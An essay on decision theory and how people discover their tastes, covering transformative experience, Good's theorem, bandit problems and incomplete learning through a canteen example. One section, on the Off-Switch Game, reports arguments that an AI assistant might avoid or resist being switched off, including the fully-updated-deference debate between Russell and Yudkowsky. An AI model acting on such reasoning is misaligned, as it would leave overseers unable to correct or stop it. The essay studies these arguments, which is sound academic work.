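This is a problem only for someone who expects to work out her preferences from her utilities. *The value of risk in transformative experience* points out that the problem doesn't arise on views that construct utilities from preferences, or that use decision theory only to evaluate choices. On those views, if a person prefers adopting to not adopting, her utilities reflect that, however she came to prefer it.

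Pettigrew answers Paul by splitting "eats Vegemite" into finer outcomes: "eats Vegemite, and it is worth 9", "eats Vegemite, and it is worth 3", and so on. Each outcome's utility is known from its description, so he can express all his uncertainty as probabilities, just as he does with the weather. The table of Ana's two candidates uses the same method. She can judge how likely each candidate is without knowing how the curry tastes. For example, she could ask people who usually share her tastes.

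Paul answers that people shouldn't want to make their most personal decisions this way, a response Pettigrew calls the Authenticity Reply. A woman deciding whether to have a child wants to imagine herself as a mother and judge that life from her own point of view. If she has one because most women like her were happier as mothers, she has let facts about other people replace her own view of her future. Paul suggests she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

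This reply no longer shows that the calculation is impossible, only that relying on it means losing something. The loss seems small when Ana asks a friend about the curry, and much larger when someone is thinking of becoming a parent. But a woman who refused to look at other people's experience wouldn't imagine motherhood any more accurately. And to decide whether discovery is worth the risk, she would still need some idea of how badly it could turn out.

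Pettigrew also considers a reply that Sarah Moss makes on Paul's behalf. Moss extends the knowledge norm from plain beliefs to credences. She thinks that credences can amount to knowledge, and that people should act only on those that do. Ana could get around the norm for plain beliefs by relying on what she knew to be probable. But a person who has never had a child may not know how likely she is to enjoy being a parent, even if she has an opinion, and then she can't do the same.

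The scale problem is more troublesome for Pettigrew's method. Saying that parenthood might be "worth 9" means something only if the 9 is on the same scale as the figure for staying childless. To check this, a woman would have to compare her present life with the life of someone who loves being a parent, which Paul says she can't imagine. With Vegemite, she could compare how much she might enjoy it with how much she enjoys other breakfasts. But having a child may also change what she cares about, so enjoyment might not be enough to provide a scale.

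If Ana can't settle on figures, she may still choose reasonably. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a decision theory in which utilities can be indeterminate. If the curry's value to her were indeterminate between 3 and 9, the curry would be neither definitely better nor definitely worse than the stew. She could then stay with the stew simply because she knows it, whereas an agent who averaged and got 6.1 for the curry would have to order the curry.

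### Finding out what one wants and coming to want something else

Pettigrew's *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) distinguishes experiences that teach a person something from personally transformative experiences, which change her utility function and need not teach her anything. Adopting a child could do both. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, similarly contrast preferences that change because someone learns about the world with preferences that change fundamentally. A child who wanted to be a firefighter and now wants to be a tax accountant may have learned what firefighters do all day, or may just want different things.

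Adaptive utility covers only how an agent discovers her preferences. In Houlding's version, her true preferences stay the same and only her beliefs about them change. He therefore disagrees with Cyert and DeGroot about fashion. They thought consumers drop old products because they have revised their beliefs about what they like, but Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes have changed.

An agent can sometimes tell in advance whether to expect to learn about its preferences or to have them change. Before Ana tastes the curry, she thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she will afterwards value it at 9 and a 2/3 chance that she will value it at 3. Her later estimate is therefore 5 on average, the same as her present one. The two must be equal if she reasons consistently and expects only to learn, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it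 now. But suppose she has tried curry, knows that it is worth 3 to her, and is sure that it will be worth 9 after twenty more bowls. Since she doesn't raise her present estimate to 9, she must expect her taste to change.

When Ana is discovering a taste, only one of her two candidate functions was ever true of her, and her credences measure how likely she thinks each is to be the true one. When her taste changes, both functions are true of her at different times, and she may be certain of both. How much weight to give each is then no longer a question about probability. It may still be easy to answer if she cares only about enjoyment, since she can put up with twenty dull lunches for the sake of many good ones.

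Choosing is harder when an agent expects her values to change. Suppose Ana refuses meat on moral grounds, and a steakhouse offers her a job. She is sure that after a year there she will no longer mind eating meat. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn discusses two strategies for such cases. In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what she will later want and plans around it, so Ana might turn the job down. In resolute choice, an agent uses her present preferences to decide what she will do later, then sticks to that decision. Ana could take the job and resolve never to eat the steak.

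Spohn thinks each strategy is reasonable in some cases, and we can't tell from economists' models which to follow. These models list the options, probabilities and utilities that the agent will have at each later stage. They can represent that Ana will no longer object to meat, but not whether she will have learned something about animals that answers her objection or just stopped thinking about them. If she expects to learn something, she has a reason to let her later self decide, but if she only expects to stop caring, she has a reason to bind herself now, as Ulysses did before sailing past the Sirens.

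## When testing the model is worth the cost

Ana has a credence of 1/3 that the curry is worth 9 to her and 2/3 that it is worth 3, so for a single lunch she orders the stew. Suppose the cook offers her a free spoonful of curry first, which is enough for her to know whether she likes it. If she does, she will order the curry and get 9. Otherwise she will order the stew and get 6. Before tasting, she can expect 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 6 = 7 from her lunch, compared with 6 if she refuses the spoonful. The difference of 1 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

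This value depends on p, her credence that the curry is worth 9. If p is below 1/2, she would order the stew without tasting, so the spoonful gains her 3 if she turns out to like the curry, and is worth 3p. If p is above 1/2, she would order the curry without tasting, so the spoonful saves her 3 if she turns out not to like it, and is worth 3(1 − p). The spoonful is worth the most, 1.5, when p is 1/2, and nothing when p is 0 or 1.

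### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information is never negative. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and adds that the value is positive if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and Hosiasson published another in 1931, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

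For the proof in Ana's case, we multiply what each dish would be worth, given each result of the spoonful, by the probability of that result.

| Dish | She likes the spoonful (1/3) | She doesn't (2/3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Curry | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Soup | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |

If Ana orders before tasting, she has to take a whole row, and the best row adds up to 6. If she tastes first, she can take the largest number in each column, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. The largest numbers in the columns can never add up to less than the best row. They add up to the same only if one dish is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

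A test can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose that, instead of the spoonful, Ana can ask a friend whose predictions about her tastes are right 80% of the time. If he says she will love the curry, her credence rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and she orders the curry because it is now worth 7 on average, 1 more than the stew. The chance that he will say this is 40%, so asking him is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If he were right only 60% of the time, his recommendation would raise her credence to about 43% and the curry's expected value to about 5.6. She would order the stew whatever he said, so asking him would be worth nothing.

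But the theorem is about the averages Ana calculates before the test. If the more reliable friend wrongly recommends the curry, she will lose 3 by listening to him.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says that without restrictions the theorem's conclusion is "clearly false". One restriction is that the agent must maximize expected utility. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) notes that agents who give extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because it might mislead them. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as someone for whom the curry's value is indeterminate between 3 and 9.

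The agent must also treat her choice as affecting what happens, not as a sign of what has already happened. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem. A psychologist who is good at predicting people has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. You may look inside the closed box before choosing. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, so if you follow it, you will refuse to look. You know that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

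Finally, the agent must be certain that she will respond to the evidence correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of any result he observes. In his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*, the philosopher Charles Peirce recalls a more ordinary case, in which a friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce tells the story to mock people who cling to their opinions, but the friend's advice was consistent with Good's theorem if he really thought Peirce would fall for bad arguments. Neth adds that any chance of responding wrongly, however small, makes free information worth refusing in some decision.

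### The price of a bowl

Usually nobody offers Ana a spoonful, and the only way to find out about the curry is to order it instead of the stew. A bowl of curry is worth 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p to her on average, and the stew is worth 6, so trying the curry costs her

6 − (3 + 6p) = 3 − 6p

today. If p is above 1/2, this cost is negative, and she should order the curry even if she will never eat there again. If p is lower, she can recover the cost only at later lunches. Suppose one bowl settles the matter and she has N lunches left after today's. With probability p, she will like the curry and gain 3 at each of them, so her expected gain is 3pN. She should try the curry if 3pN is greater than 3 − 6p, which is the same as

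N > 1/p − 2.

| Credence that the curry is worth 9 | Cost today | Later lunches must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 1/20 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 1/100 | 2.94 | 98 |

With her credence of 1/3, Ana should order the curry today if she will eat there at least twice more, even though she thinks it will probably be worse than the stew. She also shouldn't put the trial off, because each day she waits leaves one fewer lunch at which to use what she learns.

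She may have no fixed last day but care less about lunches further in the future. Suppose each lunch counts for only d times as much as the one before. All her later lunches together then count for d + d² + d³ + ..., which adds up to d/(1 − d) times as much as today's. Putting this in place of N gives the condition

p > (1 − d)/(2 − d).

If d is 0.9, her later lunches together count nine times as much as today's, and she should try the curry if p is above 1/11. If d is 0.5, p has to be above 1/3. So a patient person should try some dishes that an impatient person with the same beliefs should not.

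### Three reasons for staying with the stew

Ana might never order the curry because she is certain it is worth only 3, in which case p is 0 and no number of later lunches would make a trial worthwhile. Or she might be unsure about the curry but unable to use anything she learned, perhaps because she has prepaid for a year of stew with no substitutions. Or she might be unsure and free to switch, but think she would lose more from a trial than she would gain, as she would if p were 1/20 and she had ten lunches left.

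As with Cooke's commuter, other offers could show which reason she has. If only the cost of a bowl stops her, she should accept a free spoonful. If she has prepaid, the spoonful is useful to her only if the canteen also lets her cancel. If she is certain, neither offer gives her a reason to test the curry.

Ana fully believes that the stew is better only in the case of certainty. In the other two cases, she can stop testing without believing that her model is true, let alone knowing it.

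Peirce's account of inquiry fits only the case where Ana is certain. He describes doubt as an uneasy state and inquiry as the struggle to escape it, which ends when the doubt does. People may think they want a true opinion, but once they have a firm one they are "entirely satisfied, whether the belief be true or false". He adds that writing down a question doesn't start an inquiry unless there is a real doubt behind it. If Ana is certain about the curry, writing "Do I really prefer stew?" won't give her a reason to order anything else.

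But Peirce also thought that doubt drives people to get rid of it, which is less plausible when the doubt is about lunch. If Ana gives the curry a 1 in 20 chance and has ten lunches left, she has a real doubt and a good reason not to resolve it, and it need not bother her.

Peirce expected stubborn beliefs to give way eventually, because people discover that others disagree with them and lose confidence. A belief about one's own taste is less vulnerable to such disagreement. Ed can love the curry without contradicting Ana's belief that she wouldn't, so his opinion should shake her confidence only if she has reason to think their tastes are alike.

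*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) describes a stopping rule that does allow for doubt. A careful optimizer stops searching when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the utility of finding it, is less than the utility lost by looking further. Ana's threshold is an instance of this rule if the utility of finding a better dish is what it would add to her lunches. Schmidtz contrasts this with satisficing, or stopping at the first option that is good enough. For example, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. He bought the first house he looked at, which scored 85%.

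A satisficer doesn't have to estimate p. Ana could decide that a lunch worth 6 is good enough. Schmidtz thinks this is often sensible even for someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible, because finding the best time to stop searching also takes a search. To calculate when to stop trying toothpastes, for example, a shopper would need to know how likely she was to find a better one, and finding that out could take more trouble than the toothpaste is worth.

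### Stopping when the model is wrong

The curry is actually worth 9 to Ana. If her credence in this is 1/20 and she has ten lunches left after today's, she will stay with the stew and lose 3 at each of the eleven lunches, for a total of 33. She can't discover her mistake from her calculation, because it relies on the same opinion of the curry that it was supposed to help her check.

Ana may still be justified in stopping. Schmidtz proposes that a choice is rational only if the person didn't recognize clearly better reasons for one of the alternatives. If someone selling her house prefers an offer of $210,000 to one of $200,000, she can't rationally take the lower offer just because it is satisfactory. Ana passes this test, since she doesn't realize how good the curry is. But someone who had made up the figure of 1/20 would pass too, and Schmidtz offers the condition only as necessary for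 a rational choice, not as sufficient.

It also matters where the 1/20 came from. Suppose Ana has tried many dishes like this one and liked one in twenty. If she tried twenty more, with ten lunches to follow each trial, she would expect to lose 3 on each of nineteen disappointing dishes, or 57 in total, and gain 33 from the one she liked. She would therefore do better by 24 if she tried none of them. Her policy is a good one, even though it fails for the curry.

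Now suppose she chose 1/20 because she once had a bad curry on a plane. Her arithmetic would be the same, but she would have little reason to trust that number. She could check it, perhaps by asking whether other people who dislike airline curry like this one, but like Weatherson's shopper, she can't justify every step before taking it. To stop reasonably, though, she needs a credence that she has good reason to hold, not a true belief about the curry.

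### When the test changes the taste

Good's theorem also requires that the test change nothing else. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott later asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it to check. Pruss (2026) gives the example of starting a car to see whether it works, which uses some petrol.

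What each option would pay in a given state of the world has to be the same whether or not the agent does the test. Pruss points out that requiring each option to have the same expected utility would be too strict. Suppose someone has tossed a coin, and you may choose a bet that pays a dollar on heads or one that pays a dollar on tails. If you choose heads without looking, you can expect 50 cents. If you look first and then choose heads, you will get the whole dollar, because you would choose heads only after seeing it. Your expected payoff is higher, but looking hasn't changed what the bet pays on heads or on tails.

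A free spoonful of curry could fail this requirement. Suppose it is so spicy that the stew tastes dull afterwards and is worth s less. With her credence of 1/3, Ana can then expect

1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × (6 − s) = 7 − 2s/3

from tasting first. If s is more than 1.5, this is less than the 6 she would get by ordering the stew straight away, so she should refuse the spoonful.

A test can also change the taste it is meant to measure. If Ana would get a utility of 3 from each of the first twenty bowls of curry and 9 from each one after that, one bowl couldn't show her whether she would always dislike it or was acquiring a taste for it. She would lose 60 in utility while acquiring the taste, and would need more than twenty further lunches to gain overall. She couldn't use Good's theorem to calculate the value of those bowls, because it assumes that her utilities stay the same.

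### A machine that lets a person check its plan

Ana can find out what she likes by eating. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can learn about a human's preferences by letting the human check its plan. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure of u, the plan's worth to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

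Suppose the human knows what u is and acts accordingly. She will allow the plan if u is positive and stop it if u is negative, so waiting is worth the average of u with every negative value replaced by 0. Mathematicians write this as E[max(u, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is max(E[u], 0), by going ahead if the plan looks good on average and switching itself off if it doesn't. The gain from waiting is therefore

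E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their reasoning is exactly analogous to the theorem on the value of information. The same formula gives the value of Ana's free spoonful if u is the curry's advantage over the stew, which is either 3 or −3. With a credence of 1/3 that u is 3, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the gain is 1, as before.

Neth discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she will agree, and in that case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range were −10 to 90 instead, booking would be worth 40 and asking 40.5. As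 Rob becomes surer of what Alice wants, the gain from asking shrinks, reaching zero when Rob is certain.

All this assumes that the person checking the plan is reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In the example where asking is worth 40.5, Neth calculates that Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time. She might misspeak or be deceiving herself about what she wants. Good's theorem still holds, because Rob would lose nothing by hearing her answer if it could then book the hotel anyway. But deferring to her means giving up that option. Ana would face the same problem with the friend who is right 60% of the time. She would lose nothing by listening to him, but if she let him order for her, she would get 5.8 on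 average instead of 6.

The person may also be perfectly rational but know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine trying to help such a person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article, makes the different objection that a machine would do better, if it can learn what people want by watching them, to learn all it can that way and then act without asking. It might still have doubts that no evidence could settle, but it would average over them and so behave as if it had a single fixed utility function. Since it could foresee this, it might also resist being switched off in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the machine can learn about its objective only from the human's decision about the switch.

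*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection. Russell replied that the machine in the objection is certain of a badly wrong utility function, which could happen only if it had given the right one zero probability from the start. Yudkowsky answered that even an uncertain machine will stop exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, or once gathering information would lose more utility than it gains. The same two reasons could keep Ana from trying the curry while she still had doubts about it, and Yudkowsky is right that either is enough to remove the incentive to ask.

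How much harm this would do depends on how close the machine's final estimate is to what people really want. Russell argued that if it were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule we can now write would end up far from human values. The formula for the gain from waiting can't settle this disagreement, because it takes the machine's probabilities as given, just as Ana's threshold takes p as given.

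## What happens to choices once testing stops

Suppose 1,000 people eat at Ana's canteen. Each knows that the stew is worth 6 to them, and has a credence of 9% that the curry is worth 9 and 91% that it is worth 3. Their credences are well calibrated, so about 90 of them would find the curry worth 9. Each lunch counts for 0.9 times as much to them as the one before. At that discount factor, trying the curry once is worthwhile only for someone whose credence that it is worth 9 is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. All 1,000 are just below this, so nobody orders the curry.

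The next day they face the same decision. Nobody has learned anything about the curry, and the future counts for as much as it did the day before, so they all order the stew again and will keep ordering it. The stew really is the better dish for 910 of them, but the other 90 lose 3 a day by ordering it.

None of the 90 has reasoned badly. If all 1,000 tried the curry on the same day, 910 would lose 3 each and 90 would gain 3 each, for a net loss of 2,460. From then on, the 90 would gain a total of 270 a day, which at their discount factor is worth 2,430 today. The group would therefore lose 30 by trying the curry. The 90 can't decide to try it without the others, because they have the same evidence as everyone else and don't know that they are among the 90.

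This result depends on the discounting. Without it, the later gains would overtake the initial loss after ten lunches and keep growing. If people discount because there is a 10% chance each day that the canteen will close, each of the 90 can expect to eat there only ten times and to lose 30 units of utility in all. But if they discount only because they are impatient, they might eat there for twenty years, and after 5,000 lunches each would have missed out on 15,000 units. Someone looking back could reasonably wish she had been more patient, even though her arithmetic was correct.

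### A bad first bowl

The 90 have stopped testing while part of their model is still wrong, a state called incomplete learning. Economists often study it through bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has several machines with unknown chances of paying out and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applied this to a shop owner who doesn't know how well his goods will sell at each of two prices. Even if he experiments exactly as much as he should, he may settle permanently on the less profitable price.

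A gambler can play a machine and still be wrong about it, because a good machine sometimes starts badly. The same could happen to Ana if the curry varied from day to day. Suppose she would love it on either 80% or 20% of days, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A bowl she loves is worth 9 and any other bowl is worth 3, so the curry is worth 7.8 on average in the better case and 4.2 in the worse. Before trying it, she expects 6, the same as from the stew, so she loses nothing on average by ordering it to find out.

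If that bowl is bad, her credence in the better case falls from 50% to 20%, and the curry's expected value falls to 4.92, which is 1.08 less than the stew's. Suppose her discount factor is 0.5, so that all her later lunches together count as much as today's. In the better case, switching to curry would gain her 1.8 a day on average. So even if a second bowl could settle the question, the information would be worth only 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36, less than the 1.08 she would expect to lose by eating it. She therefore goes back to the stew for good. If she would have loved the curry on 80% of days, there was a 20% chance that her first bowl would make her give up on the better dish.

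Brezzi and Lai proved in *Incomplete learning from endogenous data in dynamic allocation* (2000) that learning in such problems will be incomplete. Delaney and colleagues attribute this result to discounting. They contrast it with their own theory, in which the main obstacle to learning is what the agent gives up to try something new.

### Which tastes an agent never learns

In Delaney and colleagues' theory, a consumer has a fixed income and can't save. Each day the shop has a random selection of goods, plus a standby such as bread, which is always available and whose value she knows. She has to eat some minimum amount of a good to learn anything about it, but once she does, she learns exactly how much she likes it, so a bad first serving can't mislead her. As Delaney and colleagues put it, an atom of apple on the tongue doesn't teach anyone whether they like apples. If it did, trying new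 things would cost almost nothing, and she would learn all her tastes.

If the agent lives forever, she will eventually try every good that she can afford and expects to like more than bread, because one day it will be on sale with only bread beside it. But she will never try a good that looks worse than bread if she would lose more by tasting it than she could expect to gain, whatever else was on sale and whatever she had learned about her other tastes.

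Between these extremes, the order in which Ana encounters options can determine what she learns. Suppose her credence that the curry is worth 9 is 15% and her discount factor is 0.9. If the stew is her only alternative, she should try the curry, because 15% is above 1/11. Now suppose she discovers a pie worth 7 before the curry first appears on the menu. Trying the curry would mean giving up a dish worth 1 more than the stew, and if she loved it, she would gain only 2 a day over the pie instead of 3 over the stew. She should then try the curry only if her credence is above 1/6, or about 16.7%. She therefore never tries it, and if it is worth 9, she loses 2 a day as a result of finding the pie first.

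Impatience and a short future make an agent less likely to learn a taste, as do other factors that change the cost or benefit of trying a good. If the good is rarely on sale, she has fewer chances to use what she learns. If it is expensive or sold only in large amounts, a trial costs more. A person with little money gives up more to buy something that may disappoint her. Delaney and colleagues therefore worry that ignorance of one's own tastes falls most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged. They also expect the problem to be worse for houses, jobs and partners, because people can't try these in small amounts.

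Being less sure can make a trial more or less likely. Each of the 1,000 diners expects 0.09 × 9 + 0.91 × 3 = 3.54 from the curry. If they instead gave a 6% chance to its being worth 12 and a 94% chance to its being worth 3, the average would still be 3.54, and the expected loss from trying a bowl would still be 2.46. But the expected gain at later lunches would be 0.06 × 6 × 9 = 3.24, which is more than the loss, so they should all try it. A wider range of possible values favors trying a dish that looks bad, because the small chance that it is wonderful is the only reason to order it. If the dish looks good, though, a wider range can put off someone who dislikes risk.

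Her choices eventually settle because her belief about each good can change only once, from her first guess to the truth, and the number of goods is finite. If she would try an untested good when only it and bread were on sale, sooner or later they will be the only goods on sale, and she will learn her taste for it. Before the last such trial, an observer may see choice reversals, in which she chooses one thing over another and later does the opposite, though nothing outside her has changed. After that trial, her beliefs never change again and the reversals stop.

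Early in life the agent loses utility because her wrong beliefs lead to mistakes and because she sometimes deliberately buys something unpromising to learn from it. The deliberate losses end when she stops testing. The mistakes become less common as she learns, but she will keep making some if there are good things she never tries. In this theory, therefore, her loss need not fall to zero even over an endless life.

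### Searching close to home

In Kapera's theory, a consumer can go on testing forever and still not find what she likes best. Her guesses never fully converge to her real preferences, because she either stops experimenting or experiments only near the best option she knows.

As an example of the second outcome, suppose Ana can ask for zero to ten spoonfuls of chilli in her stew. She usually has two. Now and then she tries one or three and finds that she likes two better. If she would like eight most of all, she will never find out this way, even though she sometimes changes her order.

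Kapera's result assumes that the consumer's probabilities satisfy a condition he calls learning monotonicity. Without some restriction on her probabilities, the result couldn't hold for every consumer, because someone who correctly believed that her taste for stew determined all her other tastes could learn them all from one bowl. Delaney and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the consumer learns nothing about one good from experience with another. Real tastes probably lie between these extremes. A person who finds she likes one curry has some reason to try another, so she may escape some mistakes that would be permanent in Delaney and colleagues' model.

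### Which errors survive

Suppose the canteen offers one of eight new dishes each day alongside the stew, which is worth 6 to Ana. She guesses how much she would like each new dish, overrating four by 2 and underrating four by 2, so her guesses are right on average. She orders a new dish only if she expects it to be better than the stew, and one taste corrects her guess.

| True value | Ana's guess | Does she try it? | Remaining error |
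|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | Yes | None |
| 9 | 7 | Yes | None |
| 7 | 9 | Yes | None |
| 7 | 5 | No | Underrated by 2 |
| 5 | 7 | Yes | None |
| 5 | 3 | No | Underrated by 2 |
| 3 | 5 | No | Overrated by 2 |
| 3 | 1 | No | Underrated by 2 |

Ana corrects three of the four overestimates but only one of the four underestimates. The dishes she hasn't tried are on average 1 point better than she thinks. Delaney and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that this happens generally. People try things they overrate and find out the truth, but avoid things they underrate, so their beliefs about untried things become too pessimistic over time. Delaney and colleagues also observed this bias in an online experiment.

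This is the converse of the optimizer's curse. An agent tends to pick options it has overrated, so the ones it leaves tend to be underrated. The remedy Smith and Winkler recommended for the curse also works here. If Ana knew how the true values were spread and that her guesses were always off by 2, she would realize that a dish she guessed at 1 must be worth 3, and that one she guessed at 3 must be worth 5. A dish she guessed at 5 could be worth either 3 or 7, so she would still expect 5. Her estimates of the four untried dishes would then be right on average.

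Pessimism therefore arises when the agent takes its first guesses at face value, not automatically whenever it stops testing. The 1,000 diners have calibrated credences, so they aren't too pessimistic as a group. The 90 who would love the curry expect 5.46 too little from it, but the other 910 expect 0.54 too much, and these errors cancel.

But even after correcting for the bias, Ana doesn't know which of the two dishes she guessed at 5 is worth 7, so she will keep losing 1 whenever the canteen serves that dish. She has also overrated an untried dish worth 3, but that error does no harm, because the stew is better anyway. Once an agent knows the value of everything it has tried, it loses value only by underrating untried options.

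### What the order of choices can reveal

Each of the 1,000 diners orders stew every day, and an observer would see the same orders if the diners had all tried the curry years ago and disliked it. Delaney and colleagues therefore object when economists treat stable choices as evidence that preference discovery isn't happening.

While a person is still trying things, the order of her choices contains more information. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, imagine a traveller who is new to Indian food. She makes these choices, which appear below in two different orders:

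| Meal | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa | Paneer, from paneer and dosa |
| 2 | Dahl, from dahl and paneer | Dahl, from dahl and dosa |
| 3 | Paneer, from paneer and dosa | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa |
| 4 | Dahl, from dahl and dosa | Dahl, from dahl and paneer |

The two columns contain the same four choices in different orders. In both, the traveller contradicts herself by choosing paneer when dahl is available and dahl when paneer is available. In the first column, she does this at her first two meals, when she is trying each dish for the first time, so she may have found out that she likes dahl better. In the second column, she has tried both dishes by the end of the second meal, and then contradicts herself at the third and fourth. Discovery can't explain that if one taste is enough to learn which dish she prefers. A theorist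 who ignored the order would have to say that she isn't maximizing anything in either column.

Their basic test therefore sets aside every choice of something the person had never chosen before. It then checks whether a single ranking could explain the remaining choices, counting only the options she had already tried when she made each one. If so, her behaviour is compatible with having discovered her preferences by trial and error.

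A stricter test also covers untried options. It assumes that the person starts with a ranking of all the dishes and moves a dish up or down only after trying it for the first time. Suppose she chooses paneer over dahl twice, then dahl over dosa, then dosa over paneer. At the second meal, she ranks paneer, which she has tried, above dahl, which she hasn't. At the third, she ranks untried dahl above untried dosa. She should therefore rank paneer above dosa, but at the fourth meal she chooses dosa. She fails this test but passes the basic one, because she never chooses between two dishes she has tried.

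Ana orders stew every day and passes both tests, and she would pass them whether the curry was worth 3 or 9 to her. The tests can therefore show that someone isn't consistently choosing by the tastes she has discovered, but they can't show that she has a taste left to discover.

Ferreira and Gravel also consider people who know what options they will have later, and describe a reason for refusing a test that is unrelated to its cost. A person may avoid vaping because she is afraid she would like it and be unable to stop. She might be more willing to try it just before a ban, when she won't have another opportunity. Someone who wanted to learn her tastes so that she could act on them would be less willing to try it then. So an observer can't assume that a person who refuses to try something expects to dislike it.

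### When evidence arrives and changes nothing

The 90 diners stay wrong because they never eat the curry, but an agent can also stay wrong after eating it. Suppose Ana's bowls vary in quality, and she is 20 times as likely to enjoy one if she generally loves this curry as if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each bowl she enjoys multiplies her odds that she loves it by 20. If she starts with a credence of 1%, her odds are 1 to 99. After one enjoyable bowl they are 20 to 99, a credence of about 17%. Her credence rises to 80% after two and about 99% after three.

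If she starts with a credence of 0, her odds are 0 and stay 0 when she multiplies them by 20. However many bowls she enjoys, she has to attribute her enjoyment to luck, hunger or a new cook. In the same way, no evidence that she considers possible can lower a credence of 1. If she was also certain that every bowl would be worth exactly 3, she considered a bowl worth 9 impossible. If she then gets one, Bayes' rule would have her divide by zero, so it doesn't determine what she should believe.

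Delaney and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the consumer gives some probability to values close to the truth. This assumption is natural if each taste is a single number and the agent is open-minded about it, but it is harder to guarantee if the agent is wrong about what its tastes depend on.

Suppose the curry's value to Ana depends on her appetite. It is worth 9 to her on an ordinary day, but only 5 when she is full. Some mornings she has a long meeting with pastries, and by the time she gets to the canteen she is full and only curry is left. Ana assumes that each dish has one value for her, so she considers it possible that the curry is worth 3, 5 or 9, but not that its value changes with her appetite. After several late lunches she concludes, with good evidence, that it is worth 5. She therefore orders the stew on ordinary days and eats curry only when she is full, so each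 bowl gives her more evidence that it is worth 5.

Esponda and Pouzo developed a general theory of such situations in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). Their agents choose among models that may all be false. In equilibrium, each agent's action is best according to its model, and its model is the one that best fits the data that the action produces. Ana's belief that the curry is worth 5 fits every bowl she has eaten, and given that belief, she is right to eat it only when there is nothing else. She could become almost certain of it without ever getting closer to the truth.

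Ana could notice that she is often full when she eats curry, and that the stew disappoints her too when she arrives in time for it on a pastry day. But she has no reason to keep track of this if she thinks that only the dish matters. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2018), Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein suppose that people pay attention only to information that seems useful according to the model they already have. A person can then keep a false model even when she has seen enough to refute it, because the model also gives her a reason to ignore that evidence. If Ana remembers her average enjoyment of each dish and forgets the pastries, she loses the evidence she needed to correct her model.

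An agent with the right set of candidate models could correct itself by running more tests. But Ana would need to test something she doesn't think is in question, such as whether the curry is better on an empty stomach. Even a free bowl would help her only if it came on the right day and she didn't dismiss the result as a fluke.

### What makes people start testing again

A small change can be enough to make the 1,000 diners try the curry, because they are uncertain about it and avoid it only because they expect a trial to lose more than it gains. If the stew runs out for one day, they have to choose between the curry, worth 3.54 on average, and soup, worth 4. Trying the curry now means giving up 0.46 at that lunch instead of 2.46, and they still expect to gain 2.43 at later lunches, so they all order it. When the stew comes back, 910 return to it and 90 keep ordering the curry.

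A discount could also persuade people to try the curry. On an ordinary day, the expected gain from a trial is only 0.03 too small to justify one, so a discount worth more than that to them would persuade all 1,000. Weak advice would also persuade them. A recommendation from a friend who is right about her tastes only 60% of the time could raise a person's credence from 9% to about 13%. That is still far too low to make the curry the better choice for a single lunch, but high enough to justify testing it.

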